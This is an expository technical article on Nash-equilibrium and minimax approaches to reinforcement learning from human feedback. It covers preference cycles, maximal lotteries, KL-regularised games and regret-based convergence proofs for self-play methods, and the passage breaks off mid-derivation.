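# Nash and minimax methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback: convergence guarantees and experiments

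## Pairwise judgements as a two-player game

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of on a hand-written reward. It grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). It is best known today for training large language models. Usually, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most pipelines convert these choices into a numerical score for each response. Nash and minimax methods instead use the choices directly as the payoffs of a two-player game, and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A policy here is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a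 language model is a policy.

### The standard pipeline

Training starts from a model that already imitates good answers. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the results: a network r(x, y) that outputs one number for a prompt x and a response y. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out, the link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

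P(y ≻ y' | x) = exp r(x, y) / (exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y')) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y'))

The sign ≻ stands for "is preferred to", and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the difference is zero, each response wins half the time, and if it is one, the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means choosing r to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected.

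The next step trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model training starts from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), but computing it requires an infeasible sum over every possible response, so developers approximate it with reinforcement-learning algorithms. As β shrinks, the exact solution puts more probability on the highest-scoring response.

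### What a single score cannot express

A reward function gives each response one score, which ranks all the responses to a prompt from worst to best. Suppose that most judges prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. A reward function that agreed with all three majorities would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that noise in the training data then determines which response ranks highest.

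Such a cycle can arise even when every judge is consistent. If three people rank the responses a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each time by two votes to one. Individuals can also have cyclic preferences. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) cites experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky from 1969 as evidence.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes much more than the absence of cycles. It requires the odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. If a beats b two times in three, and b beats c two times in three, then under the model a must beat c with odds of four to one, an 80% win rate. Judges may well prefer a to c at some other rate without their preferences forming a cycle.

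The same arithmetic shows why scores depend on which pairs the annotators saw, a weakness that Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) stress in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose the dataset for the three people above pairs a with b and b with c, but never a with c. The fitted scores predict that a beats c 80% of the time, but c actually beats a 67% of the time. A model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner avoids this problem given unlimited data and a perfect fit. With finite data, it will also predict poorly where comparisons are rare, as Munos and colleagues concede.

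### The preference game

Search-engine researchers faced the same difficulty before it became prominent in work on language models. In the dueling-bandits problem, which Yue and coauthors posed in 2009, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Most early work assumed a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) tested that assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* on subsets of 136 web-search ranking functions, using clicks from simulated users. The chance that a subset contained a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subset grew. They proposed aiming instead for the von Neumann winner, a randomised choice that wins at least half the time against every alternative. Social choice theorists had studied this concept since the 1960s, sometimes under the name maximal lotteries.

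Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with bringing this target to RLHF. Wang and colleagues note, however, that Chen and coauthors had already aimed at the same solution with an algorithm from 2022. Munos and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2023, then applied it to language models and named the approach Nash learning from human feedback. Swamy and colleagues use the older term "minimax winner" and work mainly on simulated control tasks.

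All of these formulations start from a preference function P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers response y to response y' for prompt x. The two orderings sum to 1, so a response has a win rate of exactly 1/2 against itself. Averaging over prompts, and over responses drawn from each policy, gives the preference between policies, P(π ≻ π'). The goal is a policy that solves

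max over π, min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The inner part finds the opponent against which π does worst. The outer part chooses the π whose worst case is best.

How good can that worst case be? No policy can guarantee itself more than 1/2, because the opponent can always copy it. That 1/2 is also attainable follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. For any finite table of payoffs, if both players may randomise, then

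max over π, min over π' of P(π ≻ π') = min over π', max over π of P(π ≻ π')

The equality means that it makes no difference which player commits first. The left side is at most 1/2 because the minimising player can copy the other's policy, and the right side is at least 1/2 because the maximising player can do the same. Since the two sides are equal, both are 1/2, so some policy wins at least half the time in expectation against every other. If both players use this equilibrium policy, neither gains by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

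The result requires randomisation. In the two-to-one cycle, each response loses to one of the others two times in three, so a player who must choose a single response can guarantee a win rate of only 1/3.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is 1/2 minus the policy's win rate against its strongest opponent. If that opponent wins 60% of the time, the policy's exploitability is 0.1. An equilibrium policy has exploitability zero. Many papers instead report a duality gap, which Wang and colleagues define as the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against a policy minus the policy's lowest win rate against any opponent. In a symmetric game, this is twice the exploitability. Dudík and colleagues score duels from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, which also doubles the numbers, so an "ε-approximate" winner in either paper has exploitability of at most ε/2.

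### A worked example with three responses

Munos and colleagues compare the equilibrium with reward maximisation in a case small enough to solve by hand. The case has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and three types of judge. Each type has a preference within one pair of responses and chooses with equal probability within the other two pairs. A small parameter ε raises or lowers the proportion of type 1 judges.

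| Judges | Share of population | Opinion | Winning margin above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ over y₁ | 1/6 − ε/2 |
| Type 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ over y₃ | 1/6 + ε/4 |
| Type 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ over y₂ | 1/6 + ε/4 |

Each margin is half the share of judges who hold the opinion, because the other judges split evenly on that pair. When ε = 0, every margin is 1/6, and the population has the same two-to-one cycle as before.

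To find the equilibrium, write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for its probabilities, and write m₂₁, m₁₃ and m₃₂ for the margins of y₂ over y₁, y₁ over y₃, and y₃ over y₂. While all three margins are positive, the equilibrium uses all three responses and must exactly tie with each of them:

- against y₁: p₂ m₂₁ − p₃ m₁₃ = 0
- against y₂: p₃ m₃₂ − p₁ m₂₁ = 0
- against y₃: p₁ m₁₃ − p₂ m₃₂ = 0

In the first line, for instance, the policy gains m₂₁ over y₁ whenever it plays y₂, gives up m₁₃ whenever it plays y₃, and ties whenever it plays y₁. The solution is p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = m₃₂ : m₁₃ : m₂₁. Each response gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins sum to 1/2, so dividing by 1/2 gives

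(p₁, p₂, p₃) = (1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε)

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same population, with every pair compared equally often, ranks the responses by their total win rates against the other two, which are 1 + 3ε/4 for y₁, 1 − 3ε/4 for y₂ and 1 for y₃. The reward-maximising policy therefore always answers y₁ if ε is even slightly positive, and always answers y₂ if ε is slightly negative.

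At ε = 0.02, the reward maximiser always plays y₁, which loses to y₂ 65.7% of the time, giving an exploitability of 0.157. The equilibrium plays the three responses with probabilities of about 34%, 34% and 31%. At ε = −0.02, the reward maximiser always plays y₂ instead, while the equilibrium probabilities shift only to 32%, 32% and 35%.

Munos and colleagues regard the near-even mixture as better aligned with a divided population. That is plausible here, but the equilibrium probabilities are not proportional to support. The probability of y₃ equals the share of type 1 judges, who favour y₂ over y₁ and have no opinion about y₃. Adding more of these judges therefore raises the probability of y₃ rather than y₂.

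The sharp jump also depends on leaving out the KL penalty. Near ε = 0, the fitted scores are approximately ε, −ε and 0. With a uniform reference policy, the optimum of the standard pipeline therefore gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(ε/β), exp(−ε/β) and 1, which vary smoothly with ε. At ε = 0.02, these probabilities are about 40%, 27% and 33% when β = 0.1, but y₁ gets 98% when β = 0.005. The example is therefore strong evidence against maximising a fitted reward without a penalty, but weaker evidence against RLHF with a substantial one. Researchers also disagree about whether the equilibrium is the right target in general.

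### The regularised game

Game-based methods for language models usually keep a KL penalty as well. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: estimates of the preference function are most accurate for responses like those in the training data, and developers may want to stay close to a model they already know to be safe. In the KL-regularised game each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy:

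P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π', π_ref)

Each player's penalty is added to the other's payoff, so the payoffs still sum to 1 and the value is still 1/2. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the unregularised game can have many. For example, if judges are indifferent between all responses, every policy is an equilibrium of the unregularised game.

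The regularised equilibrium has a form that invites comparison with standard RLHF. Hold the opponent fixed at π, and the best reply solves the same penalised problem as before, with the win rate P(y ≻ π | x) in place of the reward. At equilibrium the best reply to π is π itself, so

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ π | x)/β)

In this game, a response's reward is its win rate against the policy's own output. Because this reward changes whenever the policy does, finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed score.

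Because of the penalty, the solution of the regularised game can lose in the original one, but by the definition of P_β it still wins at least 1/2 − β KL(π', π_ref) of the time against any opponent π'. If β = 0.01 and the opponent always gives one response to which the reference policy assigns probability 1/1000, the divergence is log 1000, about 6.9, and the guaranteed win rate is about 43%. The guarantee is weaker for rarer responses.

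### Tables, networks and two kinds of convergence

Proofs are simplest for a tabular policy, which stores a separate, freely adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. The players can then treat each prompt as a separate game. For a language model, such a table would be too large to store. With the 128,000-token vocabulary that Zeng and colleagues report for Llama 3, there are about 10^51 possible ten-token responses.

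Practical systems use function approximation, representing the policy or the preference function with a restricted family such as linear models or neural networks. Changing the probability of one response then shifts the probabilities of others, and the family may not contain the equilibrium policy. Proofs in this setting usually assume realisability, meaning that the family contains the target function or policy.

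Even the existence of an equilibrium within the family must be proved. Dudík and colleagues let the learner randomise over whole policies from a finite set, so the finite minimax theorem applies again. Swamy and colleagues assume that the set of policies is compact and convex (any blend of two policies in the set is also in the set) and use Sion's more general minimax theorem. Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally satisfy the convexity condition, because there may be no single setting of the weights that reproduces the blended output of two others.

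When the equilibrium is a blend, a learner can circle it indefinitely without reaching it. In the cyclic game, if the learner's policy leans towards y₁, the best reply is y₂, so the learner shifts towards y₂, then towards y₃, which beats y₂, and then back to y₁. The average of these policies can still settle at the centre. Average-iterate convergence means that the mixture of all the policies seen in training approaches equilibrium, while last-iterate convergence means that the final policy does.

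For a tabular policy, it matters little whether the average policy or the final policy converges, since averaging the stored probabilities gives a single new table. To play the average exactly with a language model, a developer would have to keep many versions of the model and draw one at random for each response. Munos and colleagues cite the memory this requires as a main reason for wanting an algorithm whose final policy converges.

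## What the equilibrium policy guarantees, and objections to it as a target

An equilibrium policy is guaranteed to win at least half the time on average over all judges, but a particular group of judges may prefer its responses less than half the time. The responses it gives depend mainly on whether one response beats all the others.

### A single winner or a mixture

If a Condorcet winner exists, meaning a response that beats every other, the only equilibrium policy is to give that response every time. A policy that sometimes gives a different response loses to this one overall, because it ties when it gives the Condorcet winner and wins less than half the time when it doesn't.

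Suppose there is no Condorcet winner and no two responses tie. Every response loses to some other response, so a policy that always gives the same response can be beaten. A mixture of two responses can also be beaten, because one of the two beats the other and therefore beats the mixture, so the equilibrium must mix at least three responses. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove these results in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. The no-ties assumption always holds when an odd number of judges give strict rankings.

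A Condorcet winner can exist even when other responses form a cycle. In one example, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, but y₄ beats all three, with win rates of 53%, 52% and 51%. The equilibrium policy always outputs y₄. Cycles change the equilibrium only when they occur among the top responses.

### Maximal lotteries and the Smith set

The Smith set, which formalizes "top responses", is the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. If there are only three responses and they form a cycle, all three are members.

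Liu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium policy never gives a response from outside the Smith set. A policy that sometimes did would lose overall to an equilibrium of the smaller game played only within the set, because that opponent wins at least half the time against responses inside the set and more than half the time against those outside. But an equilibrium policy may not use every response in the set. Liu and colleagues give a four-response cycle in which the equilibrium policy gives three responses equally often and never gives the fourth, which would win only 44% of the time against that mixture.

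In social choice theory, the maximal lottery is a voting rule that Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn studied in 1984. The margin of one option over another is the number of votes for the first minus the number for the second. A lottery, meaning a probability distribution over the options, is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Dividing the margins by twice the number of voters and adding 1/2 turns them into win rates, so a maximal lottery is an equilibrium policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this still holds when some judges are indifferent, provided that those judges choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever response they see first, developers need to randomise the order.

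The equilibrium therefore has the known properties of maximal lotteries. One that matters for language models is clone consistency, which means that adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the total probability of the other responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets a stochastic version of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for fair voting.

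Standard RLHF corresponds to a different voting rule, the Borda count, because both rank options by total win rate when comparisons are evenly spread. Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the difference with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. If green is removed, blue wins under both rules.

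They reproduced this reversal by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The RLHF policy almost always answered red when green was an option and blue when it was not. The policy trained with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues answered blue in both cases. The experiment tests the theory but is not evidence about human judges, because simulated voters supplied the preferences and each answer was a single word.

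### How the optimum differs from reward maximisation

If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and one response has the highest score, that response beats every other. Reward maximisation and the preference game then have the same solution, provided there is no KL penalty.

With a penalty, the solutions differ even for two responses. Let the reference policy give a and b equal probability, let p = P(a ≻ b), and let q be the probability that the trained policy gives a. Against that policy, a wins q/2 + (1 − q)p of the time and b wins q(1 − p) + (1 − q)/2. The difference is p − 1/2, whatever the value of q. The score difference that reproduces p in the Bradley–Terry model is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The two optima are therefore

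- regularised Nash: π(a)/π(b) = exp((p − 1/2)/β)
- standard RLHF: π(a)/π(b) = exp(log(p/(1 − p))/β)

The table gives the resulting probability of a.

| Judges who prefer a | Nash, β = 0.1 | RLHF, β = 0.1 | RLHF, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52.5% | 59.9% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 73.1% | 98.3% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 95.3% | over 99.99% | 97.0% |
| 99% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Near p = 1/2, the log-odds are about four times p − 1/2, so RLHF needs a penalty about four times as large to produce the same policy. An experiment that uses the same β for both methods therefore lets RLHF move much further from the reference policy. No fixed rescaling of β makes the methods agree when preferences are lopsided, because the Nash odds cannot exceed exp(1/(2β)), which is 148 to 1 at β = 0.1, while the RLHF odds grow without limit as p approaches 1.

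This difference comes from the choice of payoff, not from the use of a game. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, consider a game with log-odds as payoffs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the payoff of y against y' is r(y) − r(y'). The opponent's score lowers the payoff of every reply by the same amount, so the RLHF policy is the best reply against any opponent and therefore the equilibrium. They show that win-rate payoffs are close to a difference of scores only when the rewards are small.

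Changing the payoff doesn't necessarily sacrifice the guarantees about winners. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the win rate t with a general payoff Ψ(t) and find the exact conditions. The equilibrium always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

If the payoff Ψ is continuous at 1/2, keeping the equilibrium policy inside the Smith set also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). The log-odds payoff satisfies both conditions.

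The same result covers errors in a learned preference model, since they act like a change of payoff. A model that puts every pair on the correct side of 1/2 will still lead to the Condorcet winner, however inaccurate its margins are. Staying inside the Smith set also requires the model's predictions for the two orderings of a pair to sum to 1. According to Shi and colleagues, several models in use don't guarantee this, including the one used by Munos and colleagues. Developers can enforce it by averaging the predictions from the two orderings.

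These guarantees about winners apply without a KL penalty. A KL penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference policy can give, including those outside the Smith set.

Munos and colleagues also note that maximising reward can conflict with winning comparisons even when the Bradley–Terry model is exact. Suppose one policy's responses always score 0, while another's score 10 in 40% of cases and −3 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average score, 2.2, but wins only 43% of comparisons with the first. A tabular policy could avoid the conflict by always giving the response that scores 10, so the conflict matters when the policy family is too restricted to do this.

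### Dependence on the comparison data

Fitted scores depend on which pairs the annotators compared, so the choice of pairs can change which option scores highest. In the colour example, if annotators compare blue with red and blue with green but never red with green, the fitted scores put blue first. If they make equal numbers of all three comparisons, the scores put red first. An accurate preference model leads to blue in both cases. In the first case it has no data on red against green, but blue is the Condorcet winner whatever the model predicts for that pair.

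Munos and colleagues see a practical advantage for preference models when developers alternate between training and collecting new comparisons. The ideal reward model changes as the policy changes, so developers have to refit it, whereas they can keep a preference model and add the new data. They also expect a preference model to be less sensitive to the data than a reward model, but call this only a "general expectation". With finite data, the game could make errors worse, because the equilibrium depends on the strongest opponent, and a response can look strong only because the model overestimates it.

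### How often preferences cycle

There is little direct evidence of cyclic preferences in people. Munos and colleagues describe cycles in individuals' preferences as a long-standing research question, citing Tversky's 1969 experiments and Klimenko (2015). For groups, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example of a cycle in real-world data. All three works predate modern language models, so they can't show how often judges' preferences between model responses cycle.

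Liu and colleagues therefore rely on probability models. Three responses have six possible rankings, and when they drew the population shares of those rankings at random, about 6% of the draws produced a majority cycle. They also prove that if at least three judges choose rankings of n responses independently and uniformly at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows.

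They extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and better responses have larger weights. A judge builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight among those remaining. The same bound holds if the weights stay within fixed limits, but its constants depend on those limits and on the number of judges. Condorcet winners also become rare. With three judges, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, because a response is ruled out if two of the three judges rank the same rival above it.

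*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda et al., 2026) cites this result to explain the limits of reward-based methods, but the result applies to a panel of fixed size. In the Luce model, a randomly drawn judge prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores log λ, so the preferences of an unlimited population contain no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel's majorities differ from the population's by chance. They are real if the panel members are the only people whose preferences matter, but they are sampling noise if the panel represents a larger public. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect cycles in the preference function P, which describes a judge drawn at random from the whole population.

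### Objections to the target

A bare majority can determine the whole equilibrium policy. In the four-response example of Liu and colleagues, y₄ gets all the probability even though 49% of judges prefer y₃ to it. In the colour example, two of the five people rank blue last, while nobody ranks red last. Equilibrium policies can preserve minority preferences, as Liu and colleagues emphasise, but only when there is no Condorcet winner.

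Maximising reward without a penalty does the same when there are two responses, so the objection isn't specific to the game. A KL penalty also weakens the objection. In the two-response calculation with β = 0.1, a 51% majority raises the probability of its preferred response only from 50% to 52.5%. The policy then depends on the size of the majority, but also on the reference policy, which may be unrelated to what the minority wants.

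The equilibrium also ignores strength of preference. If three people slightly prefer blue and two strongly dislike it, blue still wins. The result of Shi and colleagues also shows that the margins make no difference when there is a Condorcet winner. This protects the solution against errors in the estimated margins, but it also treats a large majority the same as a narrow one.

Switching to a reward model doesn't clearly solve this. A 60% win rate could mean that every judge is slightly unsure, or that 60% of judges feel strongly one way and 40% the other, and a single choice per pair can't distinguish these cases. The Borda count uses some extra information, since red gains from everyone ranking it above green, but this is also why removing green changes the winner. Measuring intensity would require richer feedback, such as ratings that are comparable between people.

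Koriyama and Liang object that a worst-case target is "intrinsically more pessimistic" than a reward-based one and may not suit generative models. In the colour example, red wins 63% of the time and blue 57% against an opponent that picks one of the three colours at random. Blue is better only in the worst case, where it wins 50% against red's 40%. The worst case is a sensible criterion if the policy may face any competitor, but less so if the likely alternatives are known. Koriyama and Liang instead propose a Markov chain that repeatedly replaces the current response with a new one, favouring responses that judges prefer to the current one. They prove that the chain's long-run distribution is close to the regularised equilibrium when payoffs are nearly differences of scores, so the choice between the two targets matters most when preferences are far from transitive.

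Some researchers want a policy to reproduce the spread of opinion, a goal called preference matching. If 60% of judges prefer response a to response b, the policy would give response a in 60% of cases, whereas the unregularised equilibrium always gives it. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff that is a smooth, learnable function of the pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium matching the desired policy, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

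Their game has no KL penalty, however, and adding one can make matching possible. With log-odds payoffs, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the two-response equilibrium matches human preferences exactly, with π(a)/π(b) = p/(1 − p). A pretrained language model is far from uniform, so the usual penalty pulls the policy towards that model's response probabilities instead of the distribution of human preferences.

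## Proofs that the average of the training policies reaches equilibrium

The simplest convergence proofs for the preference game concern the average of the policies seen in training, not the final one. They rely on regret, which is how much better the best fixed policy would have done than the learner over the same rounds. If a learner plays against itself and its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its average policy approaches equilibrium.

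### From low regret to equilibrium

Fix one prompt, and suppose a learner plays policies π₁, …, π_T over T rounds, each time against a copy of itself. Its total regret is

R = max over π of Σₜ [P(π ≻ πₜ) − P(πₜ ≻ πₜ)]

The second term is always 1/2, because any policy ties with itself. Let π̄ be the uniform mixture, which picks one of the T policies at random and answers with it. A rival's win rate against the mixture is the average of its win rates against the separate policies, so for every rival π

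P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2 = (1/T) Σₜ [P(π ≻ πₜ) − 1/2] ≤ R/T

The mixture's exploitability is therefore at most R/T. If the regret after 1,000 rounds is 20, no policy beats the mixture more than 52% of the time. The individual policies, including the last one, may still lose badly to some other policy.

For zero-sum games in general, the argument needs two learners, one for each player, and adds their regrets. Swamy and colleagues prove that the preference game needs only one, and call the resulting method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). Suppose both players start with the same policy and use the same learning algorithm, sharing any random choices it makes. Because the two orderings of a pair have probabilities that sum to 1, each player faces the same payoffs, so both make the same update and remain identical in every round. The second player can therefore be dropped, which saves the memory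 for another model and avoids training two networks against each other, which is often unstable.

The reduction works with any low-regret algorithm. Swamy and colleagues state the result as a gap of 2Reg(T)/T. Their statement agrees with the one here because they score preferences from −1 to 1, which makes their gap four times the exploitability and their regret twice R.

### Rewards from the policy's own samples

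In each round, the learner needs to know how well every response would do against its current policy. The reward for response y is therefore its win rate

rₜ(y) = P(y ≻ πₜ)

To estimate it, SPO samples several responses to the same prompt, compares them with each other, and rewards each with the share of the others it beats. With four samples, a response that beats two of the other three gets 2/3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then use these rewards as it would use scores from a reward model.

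In their simulated control tasks, Swamy and colleagues compare each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. A shared queue doesn't work for language models, because responses to different prompts aren't comparable, so each prompt needs at least two fresh samples. Human judges can't respond after every update, but the theory allows a developer to keep the policy fixed while collecting a batch of comparisons, provided the batch size grows more slowly than √T.

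### The 1/√T rate

The standard low-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, which is mirror descent with the KL divergence as its measure of distance:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η rₜ(y))

In the two-to-one cycle, y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each two-thirds of the time. If the current policy produces y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%, their win rates against it are 0.500, 0.542 and 0.458. An update with η = 1 changes the probabilities to about 50.0%, 26.1% and 24.0%. The probability of y₁ barely changes, even though it is well above its equilibrium value of one third. The policy moves around the equilibrium instead of towards it, so this proof has to use the average.

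The regret bound takes only a few steps. Let Zₜ be the sum of πₜ(y) exp(η rₜ(y)) over all responses, which normalises the update. For any fixed rival π,

KL(π, πₜ) − KL(π, πₜ₊₁) = η P(π ≻ πₜ) − log Zₜ

The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2 under πₜ, so a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives log Zₜ ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Adding up the T rounds, and using the fact that the last divergence can't be negative, gives

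Σₜ [P(π ≻ πₜ) − 1/2] ≤ KL(π, π₁)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large when steps are small, because the learner finds good responses slowly, and the second is large when steps are big, because the learner changes too much in response to its latest opponent. If the learner starts from the uniform policy over N responses, the divergence is at most ln N. Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) then gives R ≤ √(T ln N / 2), so the mixture's exploitability is at most √(ln N / (2T)). Reaching exploitability ε takes at most ln N / (2ε²) updates.

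For text, this bound guarantees low exploitability only after many updates, even though it depends on N only through ln N. There are 10^500 sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so ln N is about 1,151. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 then takes about 230,000 updates with a step size of 0.2. Below about 2,300 updates, the bound exceeds 1/2, the largest exploitability possible, so it guarantees nothing. These figures are upper bounds, so actual learning could be faster, but they assume exact updates, each of which uses the win rates of all 10^500 responses.

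Swamy and colleagues also analyse a version that updates one action at a time, which is closer to how a language model writes. Their bound for H actions from a set A is 8H√(ln|A| / T), or 2H√(ln|A| / T) in exploitability. For the same 100-token responses, the bound guarantees an exploitability of 0.05 after about 184 million updates. The algorithm also needs a separate set of probabilities for every possible beginning of a response. It is appealing in practice because common reinforcement-learning algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), approximate its update.

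If the learner sees only one sampled comparison per round, it must estimate the win rates. Swamy and colleagues divide each result by the probability of having sampled that response, which keeps the estimate correct on average but makes it very noisy for rare responses. They take their convergence rate from the regret bound of an algorithm called Exp3. The rate is still 1/√T up to logarithmic factors, but the bound contains √(N ln N) instead of √(ln N), which makes the guarantee useless for text because N, the number of possible responses, is so large.

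They prove a faster rate, close to 1/T, when one policy beats every other by at least some margin and no other pair of policies has a larger margin. This condition is stricter than having a Condorcet winner, which may win by small margins while other responses beat each other by large ones. The faster bound is proportional to N, the number of options. With 1,000 options and a winner that takes 60% of comparisons, it guarantees an exploitability of 0.05 after about 670,000 updates, whereas the general bound guarantees this after about 1,400. The faster rate gives the better bound only for exploitabilities below about 0.0001.

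### Starting from a good reference policy

The inequality above holds for each rival separately, with that rival's own divergence from the starting policy. If training starts from the reference policy, rivals that resemble it take far fewer updates to guard against. For example, if a rival always gives the same 100-token response, and the reference policy gives each token of that response a probability of 1/2, the divergence is 100 ln 2, or about 69. About 14,000 updates then limit the rival to a 55% win rate. A rival that draws 100 responses from the reference policy and submits the best has a divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6, because it can't make any response more than 100 times as likely as the reference policy does. About 920 updates are enough to limit that rival to the same win rate.

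These smaller figures don't bound exploitability, which depends on the strongest possible rival. To cover all rivals, the bound must use the response that the reference policy is least likely to give. At least one of the N responses has a probability of 1/N or less, so this worst-case divergence is never below ln N, and it is likely to be much larger for a trained language model. A good reference policy therefore gives a stronger guarantee against plausible rivals but a weaker one against strange ones. This is reasonable if the strange responses are also bad, but not if judges would like a response that the reference policy almost never gives.

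### SPPO and exact updates

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently proposed a method for language models based on the same update. They call it SPPO. Taking logarithms of the update gives

log(πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)) = η P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Zₜ

SPPO treats this as a regression problem. It samples responses from the current model, then trains the next model to minimize the squared difference between the change in each response's log-probability and the right-hand side. Direct Nash Optimization, released at about the same time, approximates the same update with a different loss.

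Wu and colleagues prove that if η is proportional to 1/√T, the duality gap of the mixture falls as 1/√T. They assume that the regression problem is realisable, and their proof then treats every update as exact. An exact update requires that the network can represent the new policy in every round, that training finds it, and that the win rates are correct. The version they trained uses estimated win rates and a constant in place of log Zₜ, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

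Their proof adapts a 1999 theorem by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, replacing ln N with the divergence from the starting model. They bound this divergence by the largest value of −log π₁(y), which they call a "(large) constant". This is the worst-case figure from above, so it is at least 1,151 for the 100-token example. The proof also sets the step size proportional to this constant, so the bound grows linearly with it. If the step size were proportional to the constant's square root, the bound would grow only with the square root.

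The theorem assumes exact updates, but the regret derivation shows how errors would affect the bound. If each update gets the log-probabilities of responses wrong by up to δ, this is equivalent to using rewards that are wrong by up to δ/η, which can add up to 2δ/η to the exploitability. With η = 0.2, an error of 0.005 in the log-probability of a whole response could add 0.05. This is a worst case, since random errors may partly cancel, but the theorem needs a small η, so even small systematic errors could add substantially to the exploitability.

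### Optimistic mirror descent and the 1/T rate

Multiplicative weights would achieve the same regret bound against an opponent that changed its policy arbitrarily from round to round. In self-play, the opponent is the learner itself, which changes slowly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, use this to obtain a faster rate. Their method, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), predicts that the next round's win rates will equal the last round's. It makes two updates per round:

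- π'ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π'ₜ(y) exp(η rₜ(y))
- πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π'ₜ₊₁(y) exp(η rₜ(y))

The auxiliary policy π' is based on the win rates observed so far. The policy for the next round adds the latest win rates a second time, as a forecast of the next round's win rates. If the forecast is accurate, the learner has in effect already responded to its next opponent.

The proof starts from a known regret bound for optimistic mirror descent. Let D be the largest divergence of any rival from the starting policy. Then

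R ≤ D/η + η Σₜ (largest change in any response's win rate)² − (1/(4η)) Σₜ (total change in the policy's probabilities)²

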